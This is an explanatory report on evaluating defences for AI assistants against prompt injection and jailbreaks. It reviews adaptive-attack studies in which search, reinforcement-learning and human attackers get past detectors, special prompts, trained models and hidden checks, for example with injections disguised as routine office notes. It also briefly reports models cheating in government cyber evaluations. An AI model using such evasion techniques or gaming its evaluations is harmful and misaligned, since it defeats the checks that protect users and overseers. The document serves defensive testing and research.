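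The objection is sound, so a field-tested entry must also name who did the measuring. Naik and colleagues faced the same difficulty and chose to give the assessor's tests and third-party tests equal credit, because independence describes who checked a safeguard and not how strongly they checked it. They require independence only for the top level. The filter's entry should list the vendor's figures beside the university team's result, which remains valid. A single ladder of grades is still useful for sorting hundreds of controls by how much is known about them, but the grades can't be averaged, and a company choosing between two controls has to read the results.

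A formal proof is harder to place on the ladder. It shows mathematically that a program has a property, such as never sending payment records to an outside address, whatever email arrives. Because a proof doesn't involve attacking the system, the ladder grades the control as "argued", the same grade it gives a control supported by a rough calculation about rate limits. This grade understates the proof's strength. The proof covers every input its assumptions allow, including attacks nobody has invented yet, which no number of test emails can do. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating formal models as a separate type of evidence.

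However, a proof applies only to the system as described. If the description omits calendar invitations, the assistant may leak the records through one even though the proof is valid. So the most informative entry is "argued (proved)", with the proven property listed under the result and the assumptions under the threat model. Testers can then target the assumptions. If an independent team attacks the running system and cannot extract the records, the control has an independent test as well as a proof.

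## What makes a test of a control convincing?

Suppose the university team had got none of its 50 emails past the filter. The filter might be strong, but the team might also have lacked skill, given up too early or used attacks better suited to another product. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one successful attack to show that a defence fails, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A test cannot prove that no attack can succeed, but a well-designed one can make a hidden weakness less likely by ruling out other reasons why the attacks might have failed.

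### Defences that passed their own tests

Much of what researchers know about testing AI defences comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model misclassifies them. For a photograph *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker computes the model's loss *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss, written ∇*L*, shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and repeats it, often hundreds of times:

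x_next = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj brings any pixel that has changed too much back within a set limit of its original value. A common limit is 8 of 256 brightness levels, so the picture looks the same to a person.

By 2018 researchers routinely tested new defences against attacks of this kind, and many defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but none proved it mathematically. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to the standard attack, but inputs that fool the model still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

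One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Like rounding, this leaves no usable gradient. In the original tests, accuracy under attack was 50 per cent. Athalye and colleagues left the defence in place but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the rounding, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. The paper proposing it described an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues estimated the average gradient over the random changes, and accuracy fell from 32.8 per cent to zero.

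The two remaining defences performed as claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks and train the model to classify them correctly. But the better of the two classified only 47 per cent of attacked pictures correctly, so a defence can perform as claimed and still offer limited protection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks but scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

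Researchers responded by testing their defences more rigorously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences that had faced an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one, although almost all had already faced such a test. In most cases the defended model ended up no more accurate than an undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams; twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked and one did not reply.

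The thirteen defences show that an adaptive test can be too weak. The teams that built them had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because someone has to study each defence and work out how it might fail. They chose the thirteen by hand to illustrate different ideas, so the results do not show what share of all defences would fail.

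Language-model researchers have partly forgotten this lesson. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection had been tested only against fixed sets of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Stronger attacks got past all twelve of the recent defences retested in the paper.

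### State who attacks and what they know

A sound test starts with a claim that it could refute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If nobody has specified what the attacker can do, a critic can claim to have defeated the email filter by bribing the administrator, and the vendor can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic.

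A testable claim for the filter might be that an outsider who has a copy of it and can send 100 versions of each email will extract payment records in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Testers then have to stay within those terms. If they extract the records through a calendar invitation, the company needs to know, but the claim isn't refuted because it covers only email.

Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how the control works. They call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. A design is hard to keep secret because many people build, sell and maintain it, and anyone can buy a commercial filter. Replacing a design after a leak is also expensive. A password or an encryption key takes seconds to change, so a well-designed system relies only on secrets that are this easy to replace.

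Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They allow a defender to keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input can qualify. A fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The email filter's threshold of 0.9 would also be a poor secret, since an attacker with a copy of the filter can estimate it by submitting slightly different emails and seeing which ones are quarantined.

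An attacker who knows a control's design may still have limited access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients, those who see only its numerical scores, and those who see only its final output. A control that resists an attacker with full access will also resist the others, but one that resists an attacker with limited access may not resist one with full access.

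Most real attackers may know very little, but Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence only against someone unaware of it. They accept that a test of a spam filter against outsiders should differ from a worst-case test of a self-driving car, and a threat model can reasonably deny the attacker access to the parameters. Carlini and Wagner did test defences against an unaware attacker in 2017, but their purpose was to show that some failed even then. Both now regret not making that purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing the test as support for assuming an ignorant attacker.

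### Set a budget and count the tries

The threat model also has to state how much effort the attacker can make. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They do not regard a defence as more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds rather than one. Nasr and colleagues similarly do not regard a defence as robust if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

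A limit on queries can be realistic if something enforces it. GCG, a program for attacking language models, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a short attack string. At a rate limit of one query a minute, that would take about 178 days. An attacker with a private copy of the system would not have to wait, so a test should set its limit on queries to the live system separately from any limit on practice with a copy.

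The number of tries matters too, as in the earlier example of 100 emails with a 1 per cent chance each. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, found that skilled attackers using prompt injection succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, that implies a success rate of 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7 per cent, per attempt. A test that allowed one attempt per case could therefore report an attack success rate below 7 per cent for a system that fails half the time within ten attempts.

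This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Suppose almost any attack succeeds in half of all cases and no attack succeeds in the rest. Attackers would then succeed in about half of all cases whether they made one attempt, ten or a hundred. If attempts were independent and each had a 6.7 per cent chance of success, the success rate would also be half after ten attempts, but it would be 99.9 per cent after a hundred. The ten-attempt rate therefore cannot be extrapolated, and testers should report the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

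Bengio and colleagues' figures come from AI developers' reports on models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the rates fell slightly over that period. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 21 scenarios. The attacker was a language model that read each response and changed its approach, for up to 15 rounds. Each round was a new conversation for the defending model. Attacks succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of cases in the first round, and in 8.3 to 19.0 per cent within 15 rounds.

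Repetition alone could explain most of this rise, even if the attacker learned nothing between attempts, because 15 independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance of success each would produce at least one success 14 per cent of the time. Whatever the cause, a test that stopped after one round would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks.

### Fit the attack to the control

Tramèr and colleagues began each attack by reading the defence's paper and source code for reasons the original test might have missed something. They then identified the one or two components the defence mainly relied on and tried the simplest attack that could defeat them. They added complexity only if that failed, and used each failure to plan the next attempt. For the email filter, a tester might notice that its training examples all contain direct commands, and so write the malicious instruction as a description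 of how the office normally works, like the note about the annual reconciliation.

When an attack fails, the attack itself may be at fault. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- An attacker with less information succeeds more often than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds successful inputs where a directed search found none.
- Some attacks fail even when the attacker may change the input without limit.

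A test result is suspicious if an attacker who can change every pixel of an image still fails to fool the system, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. For a filter that screens an AI assistant's emails for malicious instructions, a similar check is to switch the filter off and send the same emails. If the assistant ignores the malicious instructions anyway, the emails cannot show whether the filter protects it.

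Testers should use several different attacks and count the control as failing on a case if any of them succeeds. If three attacks each work on a different 20 per cent of cases, an attacker who tries all three succeeds in 60 per cent of cases, but reporting the attacks separately would show only 20 per cent. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Nasr and colleagues report that skilled humans still regularly outperform automated attacks on language models, so a thorough test also needs human attackers, which makes it expensive.

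### Measure the cost to legitimate use

Testers should use the same version and settings of a control when they test it against attacks and when they measure how much legitimate work it disrupts. Otherwise a vendor could report attack results at a strict threshold and false alarms at a lenient one.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences for an AI office assistant on 40 attack cases. A small trained classifier and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, each let 7.5 per cent of the attacks succeed. But the assistant completed 90 per cent of its legitimate tasks with PromptArmor and only 40 per cent with the classifier. Measuring only attack success would have missed this difference.

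The false-alarm rate can also mislead, because attacks are usually much rarer in real use than in a test. In the vendor's hypothetical test of the email filter, one email in six was malicious. The filter quarantined 1,060 emails, of which 960, or 91 per cent, were malicious.

Now suppose the company receives 100,000 emails a month, of which 10 are malicious. At the test's rates of 96 per cent for malicious mail and 2 per cent for harmless mail, the filter catches nine or ten of them and also quarantines about 2,000 harmless emails. In general, if a share *b* of all mail is malicious, and the filter quarantines a share *s* of malicious mail and a share *f* of harmless mail, the share of quarantined mail that is malicious is

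s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

With *s* = 0.96, *f* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.0001, this comes to about 0.5 per cent, or about one malicious email in every 200 quarantined. The employee who reviews the quarantine will probably start releasing emails without reading them, so a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, which is low in a laboratory, could make the filter unusable in an office. For half the quarantined mail to be malicious, the filter could wrongly quarantine only about one harmless email in 10,000.

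### Check the scoring

A test also needs a reliable way to decide whether an attack succeeded. For the email assistant, an attack succeeds if payment records reach an outside address. A program that searches the assistant's replies for the phrase "records sent" could count a false claim as a success and miss a transfer the assistant never mentioned. Chang and colleagues score the attack and the user's task separately because both can succeed in one run, as when the assistant sends a report to the right manager and also to the attacker.

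Tests often produce too many transcripts for people to read, so researchers use a language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes can matter more than the effect being measured. If every attack fails but the judge marks 2 per cent of them as successes, a perfect control appears to fail 2 per cent of the time. An automated attacker may also learn to fool the judge instead of defeating the control. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every apparent success by hand. This guards against inflated success rates, but finding successes the judge missed would also require checking a sample of the attacks it marked as failures.

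An AI system under test can exploit the scoring too. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability (*Updates on AISI's work*). Those evaluations measured what models can do, not how well controls work, but testers who use AI agents as attackers face a similar risk.

### Report how uncertain the result is

A result of zero successful attacks is easy to over-read. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* independent attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

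(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n for small p

This rule gives the earlier bound of about 1 per cent after 300 failed attacks, which is too loose for an attacker who can try many times. Testers would need nearly 6,000 attacks without a success to be confident that an attacker with 100 independent tries has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even once. By the same arithmetic, showing that a filter wrongly quarantines fewer than one harmless email in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless emails without an error.

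The bound covers only the kinds of attacks the testers sampled, and it assumes the samples were independent, so three hundred rewordings of the same email may amount to little more than one trial. Carlini and colleagues give an extreme example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately might find it quickly.

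When some attacks succeed, small samples still leave wide margins of error. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 per cent of runs (95 per cent interval: 36 to 80 per cent) and GPT-5.4 in 7 per cent (1 to 30 per cent). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, but neither rate is known precisely. Across all 21 scenarios, attackers' average success rates against the two models were similar, at 8.3 and 11.1 per cent, so a company whose use of AI resembles that one scenario would learn little from the averages.

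### What benchmarks leave out

Most researchers test defences against prompt injection on benchmarks, which allow fair comparisons and remove the need to write new attacks. Chang and colleagues classified injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories, to find out which attacks these benchmarks include. For example, an injection may take effect immediately or only under some condition, arrive whole or in several pieces, and affect only the current task or add a lasting rule to the assistant's memory. A defence that tests the assistant on some other task can miss an instruction that activates only when the user asks to pay an invoice.

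They then examined nine benchmarks. Most of the attacks were visible, complete in one piece, unconditional and limited to the current task. The largest benchmark has 208,095 attack samples but builds them around only four scenarios, so size was a poor guide to variety. Pairing categories from two different dimensions gives 144 possible combinations, and 19 of these (13 per cent) appeared in none of the benchmarks. Of the 36 combinations that pair two of the less common categories, 15 (42 per cent) were missing. These counts probably overstate the benchmarks' coverage, since a single example was enough for a combination to count as covered, and combinations of three or more categories were not counted.

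Chang and colleagues also ran 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, on GPT-5.6-Luna. No attack succeeded against the undefended model or with any of the defences they tried, so the original cases could not distinguish a good defence from a useless one. The researchers then had another language model rewrite each case so that the injection was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed at changing content instead of triggering new actions. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5 per cent) succeeded against the undefended model.

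By the 3/*n* rule, zero successes in 40 trials gives an upper bound of about 7 per cent. That bound was correct for attacks like the original 40 but too low for the rewritten ones. Part of the increase may have arisen because Chang and colleagues chose the model partly for its perfect record on the original cases. With MELON, a defence that compares the assistant's behaviour with and without the user's real task, eight attacks succeeded instead of seven, but in such a small sample one extra success is no evidence that MELON makes matters worse. The rewritten attacks were also not designed against any particular defence, so even this wider test was static.

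### What official guidance asks for

The UK institute has turned many of these ideas into advice for companies that develop advanced AI. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, concern measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. They do not cover the theft of models. The institute recommends five steps:

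1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally with the attackers considered and the assumptions made.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that control who can use the system and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have third parties either collect it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
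5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

A developer that follows these steps has to define success before it sees the results, which makes it harder to settle for whatever the test shows. However, the developer still writes the requirement and judges whether its control meets it. The institute accepts several kinds of evidence, from attacks by skilled testers to static tests on existing datasets, and these differ greatly in strength. It suggests that developers show their justification to outsiders for criticism and publish a version without sensitive details, which would let readers see which kind of evidence a developer relied on.

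In May 2025 the AI Security Institute and several collaborators followed up with an example safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The example connects the results of safeguard tests to an estimate of the risk of releasing the system.

Such an argument depends heavily on how the developer words the requirement. One of the institute's example requirements is that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to use the model" for malicious cyber attacks. No test can show that a developer has met this requirement, because it covers every user and every attack. A developer could test a narrower version, for instance that skilled attackers who know the design and have 40 hours each will succeed on fewer than one harmful request in twenty. Whether a system that meets this narrower requirement is safe enough to release is a separate decision,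 which depends on how much harm the remaining successes could do.

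## What happened when defences inside and around the model were retested?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences of four kinds: special prompts, training on known attacks, detector models and hidden checks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. All four kinds try to stop malicious text from influencing the model, but they don't limit what the model can do. An email assistant that could message anyone before a defence was installed can still do so if malicious text gets through.

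### How the four kinds of defence work

Special prompts are the simplest defences because they change only the model's input. Spotlighting marks where untrusted text, such as an incoming email, begins and ends, so that the model can tell it from trusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the employee's request after the email, in case the email has distracted the model from it. RPO targets jailbreaks. It uses a computer search to find a passage that, when the developer adds it to the prompt, makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks.

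Some defences change the model itself by training it on generated examples of known attacks. Developers hope the model will then also resist attacks it has not seen. StruQ and MetaSecAlign use this training against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers uses it against jailbreaks.

Detector models are guardrails that classify text as safe or unsafe, as the accounts department's email filter does. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on both harmless text and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a commercial product with an undisclosed design. Detectors are popular because a company can put one in front of any model without altering the model.

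Hidden checks rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the assistant twice, first normally and then with the employee's request replaced by a request to summarise whatever the assistant's tools returned. A summary shouldn't require sending an email, so if both runs try to send the same one, the instruction must have come from what the tools returned.

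### The retest

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, which all repeat the same steps: proposing a text, scoring the defended system's response, keeping the best attempts and revising them. For each defence, they chose the attacks they expected to work best.

- The gradient attack uses the model's internal numbers to choose each change. They used it only on RPO.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes attacks and learns from the score each one receives. It gets 32 sessions of five attempts for every case.
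- In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. The search gives up on a case after 800 queries.
- For the human attack, over 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions.

Eight of the twelve defences could be compared on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an attack succeeded at least once. The figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the GPT-5 Mini column. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, so its row gives the results for that model instead.

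| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Special prompt | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Special prompt | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5 | 96 | | 73 |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
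| PIGuard | Detector | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on the same benchmark. For Spotlighting, Nasr and colleagues compare a success rate as low as 1 per cent for fixed attacks with one above 95 per cent for adaptive attacks. However, the 1 per cent was measured with Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, which on its own let only 5 per cent of fixed attacks succeed. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30 to 28 per cent, so there was little protection for the adaptive attack to remove.

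The remaining four defences did no better on other benchmarks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in 98 per cent of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. To defeat Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get past the check and also switch the model from one task to another, for example from judging the mood of a text to spotting spam. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

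Each kind of defence failed for different reasons. Many successful injections presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request does not help against them. Attacks on the specially trained models mostly imitated the system's own instructions. The texts that got past detectors often read like routine office notes, similar to the annual reconciliation note that got past the accounts department's filter. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of real mail. Stacking several detectors did not solve the problem either.

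Keeping the MELON check secret helped a little, but the search still got past it in most cases by trial and error. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and in 95 per cent when the attacker knew its design and could write injections that took effect only in the real run.

Nasr and colleagues say these figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks, goals and attacks differ. StruQ's 100 per cent means that the attacker could get the model to print a chosen word, which is much less serious than leaking a payment record.

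The results also depend on the model. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, and Chang and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5.6-Luna. Adaptive attacks also did worse on GPT-5 Mini than on the other models. Nasr and colleagues conclude that special prompts add no robustness. Their numbers for the other models fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 47 per cent of cases with Spotlighting and 75 per cent without it. Chance may explain part of this gap, since results vary a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

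### People against programs

The human competition and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a model, a defence and a task. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A company with only a few testers therefore can't expect them to find everything the crowd found, and the search's 69 per cent may not be the most a program can achieve.

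### How independent was it?

Nasr and colleagues presented the study at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. Its tests of three defences were not strictly independent. The listed affiliations include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Google sells Model Armor. Sander Schulhoff, one of the main contributors, had published Prompt Sandwiching, and another, Chawin Sitawarin, is a co-author of StruQ. But people with a stake in a control are normally tempted to report that it works, and all three defences failed.

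Five of the researchers had a competing interest that may deserve more attention, because they had also proposed CaMeL, a different kind of defence that limits what an agent can do. Nasr and colleagues say they left out CaMeL and similar designs because these fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That is a fair reason, and they add that such designs suit only some tasks and make an agent less useful. But the study therefore contains no evidence that CaMeL is better than the defences it tested.

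Other teams have repeated parts of the work, which is the best answer to doubts about independence. In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already got past eight defences, including a version of the sandwich defence, Protect AI's detector and training on attacks (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). Their attacker had full access to the model and the defence, and used gradients to find strings of text that worked. Against each defence, attacks succeeded in more than half of 100 cases. Protect AI's detector caught 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 1 per cent of the adapted ones on one model and 10 per cent on the other.

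Both models were small and old even then. With no defence, 56 per cent of the original attacks succeeded against one of them, Vicuna-7B, so a rate above 50 per cent on that model shows little. The result for the other, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, is more striking. Only 9 per cent of the original attacks succeeded against it without a defence, but more than half of the adapted attacks succeeded with one.

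### What a weaker attacker achieves

Few outsiders have full access to a company's model, so tests with more restricted attackers are also useful. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing platform whose attacker rewrites each injection using ten strategies. If none works, the attacker makes the text less conspicuous when the defence has blocked it, or more insistent when the model has ignored it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker further. Its attacker sees only how many times an injection succeeds, and does not know which defence is in place or what the user will ask for. It gets six rounds of revision, and a single text has to work against several different requests.

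PIGuard is a convenient point of comparison because several teams tested it against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The table shows the results of adaptive attacks from three of those teams.

| Tester | What the attacker sees | Effort per target | Model | Success against PIGuard (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Responses, the detector's verdict and its confidence score | Up to 800 queries | Gemini 2.5 Pro; GPT-5 Mini | 71; 49 |
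| Geng and colleagues | Responses, including whether the defence blocked the text | Ten strategies, then refinement | Qwen3-4B | 79 |
| Ma and colleagues | The number of successes | Six revisions | GPT-4o-mini; Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28; 4.6 |

The teams agree that fixed tests make the defence look stronger than it is. In two of the three studies PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, and in the third it let through 22 to 27 per cent on average. The teams report widely different success rates for adaptive attackers, only partly because the attackers' feedback and effort differed. Geng and colleagues mostly tested a small model, and they counted an attack as successful when the model's answer contained, say, a phishing link or an advertisement. Ma and colleagues counted only harmful actions. They also required each new injection to differ from the known attacks it started from, so their attacker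 sometimes did worse than someone who simply reused an old attack. Their figures may therefore understate how often a sensible attacker with the same budget would succeed.

The success of attacks also depended on what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much they leave to outside text. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks got past PIGuard in 17.3 per cent of cases when the request stated the action and all its details, and in 54.2 per cent when the request left the action to something the assistant would read. "Tell Anna that the March total is £4,000" is a much safer request than "Deal with whatever is in my inbox", which makes a malicious email look like something the employee asked the assistant to act on.

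Some attacks contain no instructions, only false information, such as the wrong bank account number on an invoice. A detector that looks for instructions cannot be expected to notice them. Geng and colleagues planted false statements in documents that a model was using to answer questions, and the attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases both with and without the detector PIGuard.

### Defences that kept adaptive attacks low

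A few defences did much better, though often by making the system less useful. Attention Tracker, a detector, let through only 1 per cent of the adaptive attacks that Geng and colleagues tried. But it also blocked so much legitimate input that the average score on ordinary tasks fell from 74 to 15 per cent, and on several kinds of task it was zero.

SecAlign++, which belongs to the same family as MetaSecAlign, held the same attacker to a 21 per cent success rate, but its ordinary performance fell to 58 per cent. Nasr and colleagues reached a much higher attack success rate, 96 per cent, against MetaSecAlign, but the attackers differed greatly in ability. Geng's team used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the attacks, while Nasr's team used Gemini 2.5 Pro for its search.

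The most encouraging results come from system-level defences, which restrict the agent's actions and so do not depend on recognising malicious text. Ma and colleagues tested four of these, Progent, DRIFT, ROPE and CaMeL. Progent allows only the tool calls that suit the user's request. DRIFT does something similar but also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the task. ROPE accepts a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace the detail to the user. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 52.4 per cent of cases with no defence, 7.7 per cent with Progent and 6.4 per cent with DRIFT. Even on the vaguest requests, no more than 11 per cent of attacks succeeded against Progent, DRIFT or ROPE.

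CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT's weakness seems to be its language-model judge. Adaptive attacks succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as the fixed attack on every model, although their success rates stayed below 10 per cent.

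Members of the team that ran these tests also built DRIFT, ROPE and PIGuard, so only Progent and CaMeL had an outside tester. The tests used the weaker attacker, who had six revisions and did not know the design. None of these studies fairly tested a system-level defence against the stronger attacker, so the low rates cannot be compared with the 71 to 99 per cent in the first table.

Training may also be a better defence than the older examples suggest. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that defences should check whether the assistant's next action follows from the user's request, rather than whether a text looks like an injection, as existing defences do. An attacker can reword the text but not the request. Their defence, RETA, trains a model to reason about whether each action follows from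 the request before taking it.

RETA also trains on a deliberately varied set of attacks. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on attacks that another model had learned to write. Those attacks were mostly variations on two templates, and the trained model became more vulnerable to a family of attacks left out of the training, whose success rate rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. RETA therefore rewards its practice attacker for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding.

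Six adaptive attacks, each run on 40 cases, succeeded against RETA an average of 2.92 per cent of the time on one model and 3.75 per cent on another, or about seven and nine times in 240 runs. No single attack reached a 10 per cent success rate. The result is promising, but it comes from RETA's own developers, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign also looked strong at this stage.

He et al. report that adaptive attacks roughly doubled the average success rate against existing defences, from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent on one model. This probably overstates the effect of adapting, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had picked for being vulnerable.

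### Is such a strong attacker realistic?

A vendor could reasonably object that no real outsider gets 800 tries and can see the detector's confidence score. An attacker who emails the accounts department may get no response if the filter quarantines the message, and a few dozen strange emails from one sender might prompt someone to investigate.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they aimed to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to defeat. They follow the security convention described earlier, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. They accept a defence that relies on computational difficulty, as encryption does, only if current technology can't break it.

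The search rarely needed its full budget. Among successful searches on Gemini, the median number of queries was 14 with Spotlighting, 21 with PromptGuard and 46 with PIGuard. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. At the rate limit of one query a minute discussed earlier, 46 queries take less than an hour. The confidence score is also easier to obtain than it sounds, because anyone can download several of these detectors and practise in private. Competitors in the human attack produced hundreds of successful injections without the score or any description of the defence.

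So the objection is strongest when the attacker cannot practise, perhaps because the company has built its own detector and reveals nothing about what it blocks. Ma's attacker is closer to that situation, and the rates against PIGuard were 28 and 4.6 per cent. A company may accept those rates for leaked meeting notes but not for payment records.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as an easily installed barrier against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. Many attackers probably just copy a known text and move on if it fails. The fixed-attack column in the first table roughly shows how well detectors would do against them. PIGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 30 per cent to zero, and Protect AI's detector halved it. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely changed it, so a company can't assume that every detector will provide even this modest protection.

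The PIGuard detector can also reduce how much ordinary work a model completes. With PIGuard, Gemini completed 39 per cent of its ordinary office tasks, compared with 74 per cent without it. In tests by Geng and colleagues, where models mostly answered questions about documents, PIGuard reduced the average score only from 74 to 72. A company would have to try the detector on its own mail to see which result is closer to its own.

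In one scenario of the competition, 11.1 per cent of ordinary people's submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without MELON, a hidden check, and 0.4 per cent succeeded with it. Some or all of that difference may be due to the skill or effort of the people who tried each version. Participants probably differed in this way in another scenario, where 23.8 per cent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the detector PromptGuard and 9.3 per cent without it, since a detector is unlikely to help attackers.

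### The grades after retesting

All four kinds of defence in the first retest have moved up to "independently tested", and the tests were adaptive. None is field-tested, because nobody in these studies measured how many attacks the defences prevented in real use.

| Kind of defence | Evidence grade | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Special prompts | Independently tested | Failed on most models: 95 to 99 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47 to 69 on GPT-5 Mini |
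| Training on known attacks | Independently tested | Failed against strong attackers (96 to 100 per cent); SecAlign++ held a weaker one to 21 per cent |
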